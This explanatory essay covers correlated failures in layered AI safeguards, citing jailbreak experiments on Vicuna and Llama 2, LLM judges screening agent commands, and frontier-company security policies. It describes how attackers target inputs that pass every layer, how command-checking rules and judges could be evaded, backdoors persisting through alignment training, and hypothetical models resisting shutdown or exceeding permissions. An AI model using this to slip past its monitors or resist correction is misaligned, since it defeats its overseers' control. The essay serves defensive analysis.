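Here $\rho$ ranges from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete correlation. Adjusting for correlation is much better than ignoring it, but $\rho$ is not the same as $\phi$. For two layers that each miss 10%, $\rho = 0.3$ gives a joint failure rate of 2.0%, while $\phi = 0.3$ gives 3.7%. A designer who measured $\phi$ and used it as $\rho$ in this formula would therefore underestimate the joint failure rate.

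*CivicShield* also argues that its layers should overlap little because they come from five different fields, including aviation safety and cryptography. This is a reason to hope the layers are independent, but their independence still has to be measured. Three of the seven layers depend on understanding what a message means, and *CivicShield* accepts that an attack that fools one of these may fool the other two.

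### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several layers at once, as when a flood disables both the main pump and the backup pump. Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes by having several teams write the same program separately. If the teams made different mistakes, a computer could run all the versions and use the majority's output.

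In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 independently written programs would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by coincidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same difficult places. It also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure.

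The programmers did not have to copy from each other for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown a year earlier that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that two layers each miss 55% of hard inputs and 5% of easy ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Suppose also that, on any particular input, whether one layer fails has no effect on the other. Both layers will miss

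$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 3.25\%$$

of inputs, over three times the 1% that multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest. The correlation is $\phi = 0.25$, although the layers may work in completely different ways.

More generally, let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two layers miss input $x$. Averaging over inputs, the chance that both miss is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_1 m_2] = \mathbb{E}[m_1]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2).$$

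The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both layers. It can also be negative, and Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that deliberately using different methods can in principle make joint failures rarer than they would be if the layers failed independently. For example, suppose half of all attacks are in code and half in plain English. One layer misses 20% of the attacks in code and none in English, while the other does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% of attacks, but no attack gets past both.

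Ghanem worries about companies that use AI models to write software, review it and test it for weaknesses. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. A reviewer based on one of these models may overlook the flaws that another tends to produce. Under traditional standards, a checker is independent if it belongs to a separate organisation with its own management and budget, so two companies could meet the standard while using the same model.

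Ghanem proposes a more direct test. The reviewer gets some flawed code from the model it is meant to check and some from elsewhere, and the test compares how often it misses the flaws in each. If it misses 30% of the flaws in the first set and 10% in the second, the two models share blind spots. Ghanem says that shared failure across all three tasks of writing, reviewing and attacking code is still a hypothesis.

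### An attacker looks for the shared holes

All of these calculations average over the inputs that a system happens to receive. An attacker will not send an average input. In the example with hard and easy inputs, accidents get past both layers 3.25% of the time, but an attacker who has worked out which inputs are hard can send only those, and will succeed

$$0.55^2 \approx 30\%$$

of the time. The designer who multiplied two failure rates of 10% expected 1%.

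This is again the difference between average and worst loss, which is easy to overlook with layered defences because each layer's average loss looks reassuring. An attacker needs only one input that passes through every layer, and can take all the layers into account when searching for it. There are far fewer such inputs when the layers have different weaknesses, as with the pair that divides attacks into code and English.

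Published failure rates may also come from attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and co-authors (2025), cited in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

The most detailed measurements of shared failure in AI safeguards come from Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights that is fairly easy to jailbreak:

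- a filter that blocks improbable strings of text
- a statistical test for unusual tokens
- a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or harmful
- two probes, which look for signs of a harmful request in Vicuna's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle
- an instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse
- a procedure that makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each, and goes with the majority.

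Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a computer search to find attacks that would draw harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests. The search repeatedly combined sentences that framed the request in different ways and kept the versions that worked best. They ran it three times against each safeguard separately. With no safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the altered copies cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

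Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, $\phi$ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared separate runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguards, and those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of shared blind spots, since repeated attacks on an unprotected model were about as correlated.

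The safeguards seem to fail together mainly because Vicuna answers some forbidden requests much more readily than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the association between safeguards, depending on the calculation method. The safeguards still don't fail independently, but the experiment gives no reason to think that their particular combination makes them fail together.

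An earlier version of the study reported correlations from 0.30 to 0.75, and other researchers have cited those figures. That version was flawed because it used the same random numbers for searches against different safeguards. If two safeguards had no effect, the search could proceed identically against both, and they would appear to fail together. The corrected version uses separate random numbers for every search.

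Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find that the safeguards failed together because they all protect the same underlying model, but they say their data neither require this explanation nor rule it out. The design of the test questions and the automated grader that decided which answers were harmful might also have contributed. Finding out would require keeping the safeguards the same and changing the model. The cause matters because a company should replace one of two safeguards that have the same blind spot, but if certain requests are simply easy to get answered, it may do better to retrain the model on those requests.

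### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked all the safeguards together, because a company's customers face them all at once. They then tested the combined safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the forbidden requests, and counted the refusals.

| Safeguards around Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
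| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 3% to about 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled the refusals. The refusal rates would be lower for ordinary customers, since the test prompts were chosen to resemble dangerous ones. Even so, the possible gain in security is far too small to justify the added refusals.

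The layers also interfered with each other. The full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused by itself. Adding up the separate safeguards' refusals would have predicted a refusal rate of 60%, but the actual rate was 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that Vicuna receives, so later safeguards receive different input than they did when tested alone.

Testing layers separately also underestimated how often attacks succeed. Without the guard model, 47% of requests got past all six remaining safeguards when each was tested alone, but 57% of attacks succeeded against the six combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, which only a test of the whole stack can reveal.

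Luck in the search may explain part of it. By the formula for $\phi$, two attacks on an unprotected model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of requests. Someone who treated these as tests of two safeguards might conclude that the pair stopped 7% of requests, although there were no safeguards. A single attack on the assembled stack has to be lucky only once.

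The guard model's excellent result also depended on the attacker. In a second experiment, another language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the first search, and did much worse than that search against six of the seven safeguards. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 19% of the time instead of 3%, so a company that tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated its best layer. The first search produced prompts that the guard model could recognise as jailbreaks, whereas the attacking model rewrote requests to seem innocent.

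One of the weaker layers is better evidence for defence in depth. The filter for improbable text stopped none of the fluent prompts, but it blocked every prompt that used an older trick, which adds a fixed string of near-gibberish to the request. Without safeguards, that trick worked 32% of the time. The filter also refused no harmless prompts that Vicuna would have answered. A layer like this has little downside and forces attackers to use a different method. It adds little to a system that already has the guard model, which also stops the older trick, but a company might still want it in case the guard model fails.

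When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with Llama 2, a model that refuses much more readily, none of 300 attempted attacks got through all seven layers. However, the stack also refused every harmless prompt, and Llama 2 already refused half of them without any safeguards. Without the guard model, the six remaining layers let through 6.3% of attacks, slightly more than the 5.3% that the best of them let through alone. Both models are small and old, and the attacks were single messages, so the results may not apply to the safeguards around leading commercial models.

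### Rules and judges for agents' actions

Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers judged text, while Yang studied layers that check an agent's actions before it takes them, such as running a command that deletes files. One layer was a set of hand-written rules that check a command for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI.

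The test included 560 dangerous actions. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of them. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions, but they both missed 29. The rules missed 75, more than either model, but these were mostly different from the actions the models missed. The expected numbers below are calculated from each layer's own misses.

| Pair of layers | Shared misses expected if independent | Actual shared misses |
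|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6 | 29 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10 | 43 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10 | 49 |
| Rules and Haiku | 8 | 9 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13 | 10 |

Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would do equally well. For two layers with the same miss rate $p$ and a joint miss rate $P$, it is the $n$ that satisfies $p^n = P$. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% and jointly missed 5.2%, which gives $n \approx 1.3$, so using both provides about as much protection as one and a third independent layers. The rules plus any one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1 layers.

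Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and paired it with OpenAI's judge. Under the stricter scoring method, the pair was worth about 1.3 layers, no better than two Claude models. This fits Ghanem's argument that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

Under the stricter scoring, which counts referring an action to a human as a miss, 35 dangerous actions got past both Haiku and Opus. Adding Sonnet reduced that number to 32, and adding OpenAI's judge reduced it to 19. When Yang added the rules, only two were left. This is the best evidence here that layering can work, and it came from adding a different kind of layer that takes little compute.

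Improving one layer does not always improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' misses by 20%, but the judges already caught every additional action that these rules caught. An engineer who measured only the rules would have reported a clear improvement in security, even though customers were as exposed as before.

Yang's results give reasons not to rely too much on the rules. On one collection of actions, mostly about cloud services, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones, and a layer that misses that many is not much help even if it is independent. On a collection from another research team, every layer did badly, and the rules were only about halfway between complete independence from the judges and complete overlap with them. Yang's tests for independence were inconclusive, so he claims only that he detected no correlation between the rules and the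 judges.

He also draws no conclusion about why the judges fail together. The difficulty of the actions accounts for between 32% and 62% of their excess shared failures, depending on how he measures it, and the rest does not necessarily come from a shared mechanism. Disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than undisguised ones did, so disguise seems an unlikely cause.

The biggest limitation is that nobody tried to beat the system. An attacker who knew the rules could rewrite a command to match none of them, then look for a version the judges also accepted. The rules and judges might still work well together against accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database. Against a deliberate attack, a checker that denies a whole type of action is harder to evade than one that looks for suspicious text.

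### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to training a model to have safe aims, where there may be no outside attacker. They compare seven techniques for aligning very capable models and ask which of seven general conditions might make each one fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, although with notable variation.

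In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In a variant, another AI rates them according to written principles. Both methods train the model to produce answers that a rater approves of, so they are not fully independent layers of defence, and both could fail if a model became good at producing answers that only seemed right.

Some conditions threaten almost all safety measures at once. A company under competitive pressure may drop several measures, however different they are technically, if they make its model slower, more expensive or less capable. A sudden jump in a model's abilities could also defeat several techniques that worked well on weaker models.

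There is some experimental evidence that layers can fail together. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and co-authors (2024), who gave models a backdoor and found that standard alignment techniques (human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training) could together fail to remove it. Someone who had assumed that each technique had an independent chance of success would have been far too confident that the backdoor would be removed.

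Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses from existing techniques to a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. For example, if an existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.75 between their failures, reduces the joint failure rate to 7.75%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, reduces it to 3%.

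They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist being switched off, it would be valuable to have another training method ready. This kind of defence in depth does not require using every layer at once, which matters because some alignment techniques are hard to combine.

The analysis is theoretical, and we cannot infer from a list of shared conditions how likely any of them is. Two techniques might share five conditions that almost never occur, while another pair shares only one that occurs constantly. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these differ from the techniques they compared. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure $\phi$ for catastrophic failures of models that do not exist yet, and a careful argument about shared weaknesses is more useful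 than assuming there are none.

### What the layers stand on

Safeguards that work in different ways may still depend on the same server, configuration file or administrator password. An attacker who gains control of that server can turn the layers off instead of finding a prompt that gets past all of them. An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's filters.

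Let $q$ be the probability that an attack disables every layer at once. If there are $n$ layers that otherwise fail independently with probability $p$, the chance that the attack succeeds is

$$q + (1-q)\,p^n.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in 10,000 for the five layers that each miss 1% of attacks. The total is then also about one in 10,000, a million times the original figure of one in ten billion. A sixth layer would make no noticeable difference, but halving $q$ would halve the risk. This is another way safety can depend on security, because beyond a certain point the only way to make layered safeguards more effective is to protect whatever they have in common.

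One remedy is for the layers to share less. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different people, as some bank vaults do. A company could run its output filter on a separate computer with its own administrators, or leave the final decision about a large payment to the bank. An attacker would then have to break into two places. This helps only if the two places are separate, since an attacker who tricked one employee with access to both would still defeat every layer.

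Extra layers can also increase $q$, because each one is more software for an attacker to exploit. As an invented example, suppose that every layer misses 1% of attacks independently, but also gives the attacker a one in 100,000 chance of taking over the server through a flaw in the layer itself:

| Number of layers | Attacks that pass every layer | Attacks that take over the server | Total, per million attacks |
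|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 40 | 40 |

The third layer makes the system much safer, but the fourth makes it slightly less safe, even though it fails independently of the others and catches 99% of attacks. The fourth layer would be worth adding if engineers could isolate it so that an attacker who broke into it could not reach anything else.

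## Do laws, standards and company rules put security first?

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written rules that treat security as a foundation for other properties, a condition a system must meet before anyone trains or releases it, or one requirement among several. The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners describe it as a foundation, at least in their introduction, but later rules mostly don't repeat that claim. Standards tend to include security as one requirement among several, and the conditions for training or release usually cover security and safety together.

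### Standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on the 2023 guidelines. Under its second principle, developers should design an AI system "for security as well as functionality and performance". This is a weaker claim than the one in the guidelines, because a developer can follow the code without believing that anything else depends on security.

The code is voluntary. Its 13 principles are divided into provisions, which use "shall" for requirements on anyone who follows the code and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall make sure that everything they release has been through a security assessment, but the code does not set a standard that the system has to meet. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, the code does not require them to keep the system off the market. They shall instead tell the companies that run the system,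 which shall tell the users. Companies that run AI systems may also take into account the cost of a security measure and how much risk they are willing to tolerate.

Some of the code's advice would improve safety even if nobody attacked AI systems. Under the code, AI systems shall withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure" as well as hostile inputs, and shall have only the permissions they need on other systems. Developers shall also manage the risk from abilities that a system doesn't use, such as image processing in a model that a company uses only for text.

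ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the British code into an international standard. In 2025 it issued a technical specification that expands the code's 13 principles into 72 items an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. That December it adopted a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse this standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This gives it more standing than the British code, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or a customer requires them to.

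The wording of the second principle barely changed. The word "baseline" in the title means a minimum level of security and does not imply that other properties depend on security. ETSI mentions safety mainly when it defines guardrails as rules that limit a system's behaviour to ensure "safety, reliability, and alignment with ethical or operational guidelines".

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats validity and reliability, not security, as the base of trustworthy AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its diagram puts "valid and reliable" underneath most of the others and calls it a "necessary condition of trustworthiness". "Secure and resilient" is in the row above, alongside safety, explainability, privacy and fairness. Accountability and transparency run alongside the whole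 diagram because they relate to all the other characteristics.

The British-led guidelines say that a system must be secure to be reliable, while the US agency NIST says that it must be reliable to be trustworthy. These claims are compatible, since an attacker can make a reliable system unreliable, and there is little point in trusting a secure system that gives wrong answers. Either security or reliability is a defensible foundation, depending on whether a committee is thinking mainly about attackers or about products that don't work. NIST also warns that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, and leaves organisations to decide how to balance them.

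In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a newer document specifically about security, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and asked for comments by the end of January. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft adds advice on AI to each outcome listed in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. One of the three areas the advice covers is the security of AI systems themselves. The other two are using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

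The profile was still a draft in November 2026, after three public working sessions that spring. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The page was renamed because of an executive order President Trump signed in September. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents that are not laws. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

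### European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lives. It also lists attacks that designers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs that make a model err.

Article 15 therefore lists security as one of three properties, and other requirements cover data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets all of these requirements before putting it on the market, so a system that fails on security cannot pass by doing well on accuracy. This may be the most sensible arrangement for a product that could hurt people, since no one has to decide which property is more fundamental.

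The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws already cover. The postponement covers both accuracy and cybersecurity, so it does not show that legislators considered either less important.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". Developers have four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The fourth duty is security in the ordinary sense, and the first uses a security technique to learn about safety.

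Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a 2025 code of practice spells out these duties in a chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, a condition that covers both safety and security. They also set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to keep out, and choose protections to match.

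Signatories need not meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for confidentiality, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. But an intruder could still plant a backdoor in the weaker model and harm its customers, even though a better model is available for free.

### Five levels of protection

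Company rules on security mostly concern model weights. Several of them use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each of which should stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker. RAND illustrates each kind by the people, time and money behind a typical operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation |
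|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their routine operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

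The scale measures how hard the weights are to steal, so a company could reach level 5 with a model that gives dangerous medical advice. A well-run security department is not enough to reach that level. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, considers it impossible at present.

Leading developers say they will protect a model more heavily as it becomes more capable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches levels of dangerous capability to RAND's security scale. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and roughly level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and during development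 for one with "Critical" capability.

OpenAI's second threshold matters because weights can be stolen as soon as training has made them useful, so a company that waits until release to secure them might be too late. Safeguards against jailbreaks by members of the public only need to be in place by release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

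| If models could... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones | Make jailbreaks difficult and prevent opportunistic theft |
| replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Apply the same protections to more uses | Security of about RAND level 4 |
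| sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report on the models' behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that they will not do so |
| automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, full logs of critical AI development, tests of alignment | About RAND level 4, and protection against insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic calls its current protections "ASL-3", for AI Safety Level 3, although much of what the label covers is security. Its 2024 plans for these protections included giving employees access to model weights only temporarily and with another person's approval, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

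In May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard to stop requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. Anthropic was at least right to judge the security measure by how much it would reduce a particular harm, but the same argument would be a poor one for a model so dangerous that a single thief could cause a catastrophe.

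### Does the gate hold?

Before 2026, Anthropic seemed to have the industry's clearest rule making security a condition for training and deploying models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed this language and moved RAND level 4 from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The protections already in place stayed.

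Anthropic's reason is that one developer cannot control the total risk. If careful developers stopped to improve their protections while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

An invented example shows what has to be true for the argument to work. Suppose that five companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The total risk is

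$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$. But its customers and staff may move to the other four, which may also feel less pressure to be careful. If this raises each one's risk to 1.3%, the total becomes $1 - 0.987^4 \approx 5.1\%$, slightly higher than before the pause. The break-even point is about 1.25% each, and nobody knows whether the real risk would be above or below it. A pause could also reduce the other companies' risk. Williams and Freund think it would be a credible sign that the danger was serious and might prompt governments to act.

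The argument is stronger for protecting weights than for most other safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that wants a powerful model can take whichever is easiest to steal. If two companies have equally good models, and one is at level 4 while the other is at level 2, the thief will go to the second, and the first will have spent a lot of money for little public benefit. But if one company's model is far ahead, its security matters a lot. Anthropic's remaining commitments are roughly consistent with this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay as needed to catch up if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong protections. Otherwise the policy requires no delay.

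Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But the old promise was never absolute, because an escape clause would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same capabilities without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, makes the same point. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would probably break.

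If reaching a capability threshold means expensive security or a pause, a company that assesses its own models has a reason to decide that they haven't reached it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold was dropped because it was badly drawn or because it had become inconvenient.

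Anthropic has replaced the old promise with regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them, and the company itself judged that it had succeeded. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment among his reasons for doubting what the company stands for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

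The pauses of 2026 are better evidence of companies' priorities than the wording of their policies. In August, OpenAI paused any work on its Astra model that did not meet new security requirements, though work that met them could continue. The pause came during development, which is when the company's framework says security should be able to stop work on the most dangerous models. A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, so the company has acted on both security and model behaviour within a short time.

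Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new models. Delaying a model's release protects the public from it, but the model already exists and can be stolen. If training is delayed, there is no new model to steal.

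Anthropic paused for six weeks over security concerns, nine months after it gave up its promise to stop. This suggests that the promise wasn't the only thing making the company careful. The pause was short, though Amodei considers it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Outsiders also can't rely on a voluntary pause, because the company can end it whenever it likes.

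Both companies have proposed checkpoints that they would not control, and neither proposal ranks security above safety. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. Such a case would be hard to make without discussing security, for the reasons Bloomfield and colleagues gave about infusion pumps. Amodei's proposal, as Mathur describes it, would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training or internal use, and would let regulators block models with unacceptable risks.

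American companies have signed a much weaker, voluntary agreement. In the White House accord of September 2026, they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. The quoted phrase covers both an agent hijacked by a criminal and one that breaks into a computer on its own to finish a task, so the commitment applies whether the cause is a failure of security or of safety.

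### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

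The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that this explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, replied that the AI Security Institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. These replies are only partly convincing. In 2023 the government had said the institute would evaluate AI's effects on society, so the plan had become narrower even if the day-to-day work had not.

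The institute's work since then suggests that "security" in its name is a loose term. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its permissions when nobody was attacking it, which is a safety question by any of the definitions discussed earlier. The renaming seems not to have stopped work on dangerous behaviour by models. But fairness, already the property with the least evidence on how it holds up under attack, has lost the attention of one of the few public bodies with early access to leading models.

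The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name but not adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre would help American companies, test their models for risks to national security, and look for weaknesses and hidden behaviour in foreign models. By October 2026, the Commerce Department's testing unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still describes it as evaluating advanced models "for safety and capabilities". It also reports a plan to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, partly because of trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Who the evaluators report to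 may matter more than the unit's name.

### One team or two?

A company makes the same choice on a smaller scale when it decides who is responsible for safety and who for security. The Red Hat paper recommended parallel structures for the two under one risk management function. Developers of the most capable models have reasons to bring them closer together, because for those models the same measures often serve both.

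Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and for training that departs from its published principles. A hacker, a dishonest engineer and a misaligned model might all leave the same trace, such as an unexplained copy of some weights. If two teams kept separate logs, each would have only half the evidence, and they might spend the first day of an incident deciding which team should handle it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security, and sandboxes that isolate models from other systems, among the measures that limit harm from misalignment, so a safety team would need to know how well the sandboxes worked to write that part of the report.

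A joint team can also move people to where they are most needed. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it assigned more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards as one effort. Many of the staff it had already moved came from the teams that train and run its models. They may know more about how those systems break than a security specialist hired from a bank.

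Security staff want fewer people to know how a model works, while safety staff want more people to check it, and a company ought to have that argument in the open. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped giving fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, because some of the information was too sensitive to spread through a growing company. It now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will get them. That is a reasonable compromise, but somebody had to speak for each side. If one manager is responsible for both, the side with the more urgent deadline may win without anyone else hearing about the disagreement. Security has an advantage because a break-in is a definite event that makes the news, while a model that is slightly unfair to some of its users may go unnoticed for years.

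A team that decides both which attackers and which accidents to worry about can also bring the same blind spot to both lists, much as similar training led Knight and Leveson's programmers into the same errors. The British code avoids some of this problem by dividing responsibility. Whoever controls the data specifies how to protect it, the developer should check that the system includes those protections, and independent testers should look for what both have missed.

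It seems best for the same engineers to draw up one list of threats and hazards, keep one set of logs and respond to incidents together, while two people who do not report to each other can each delay a release. This slows releases somewhat, and it won't help if both people report to a chief executive who has already announced the launch date. Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement on its risk reports to the chief executive and one other officer. It requires explicit approval from the board and an independent trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies are already taking.
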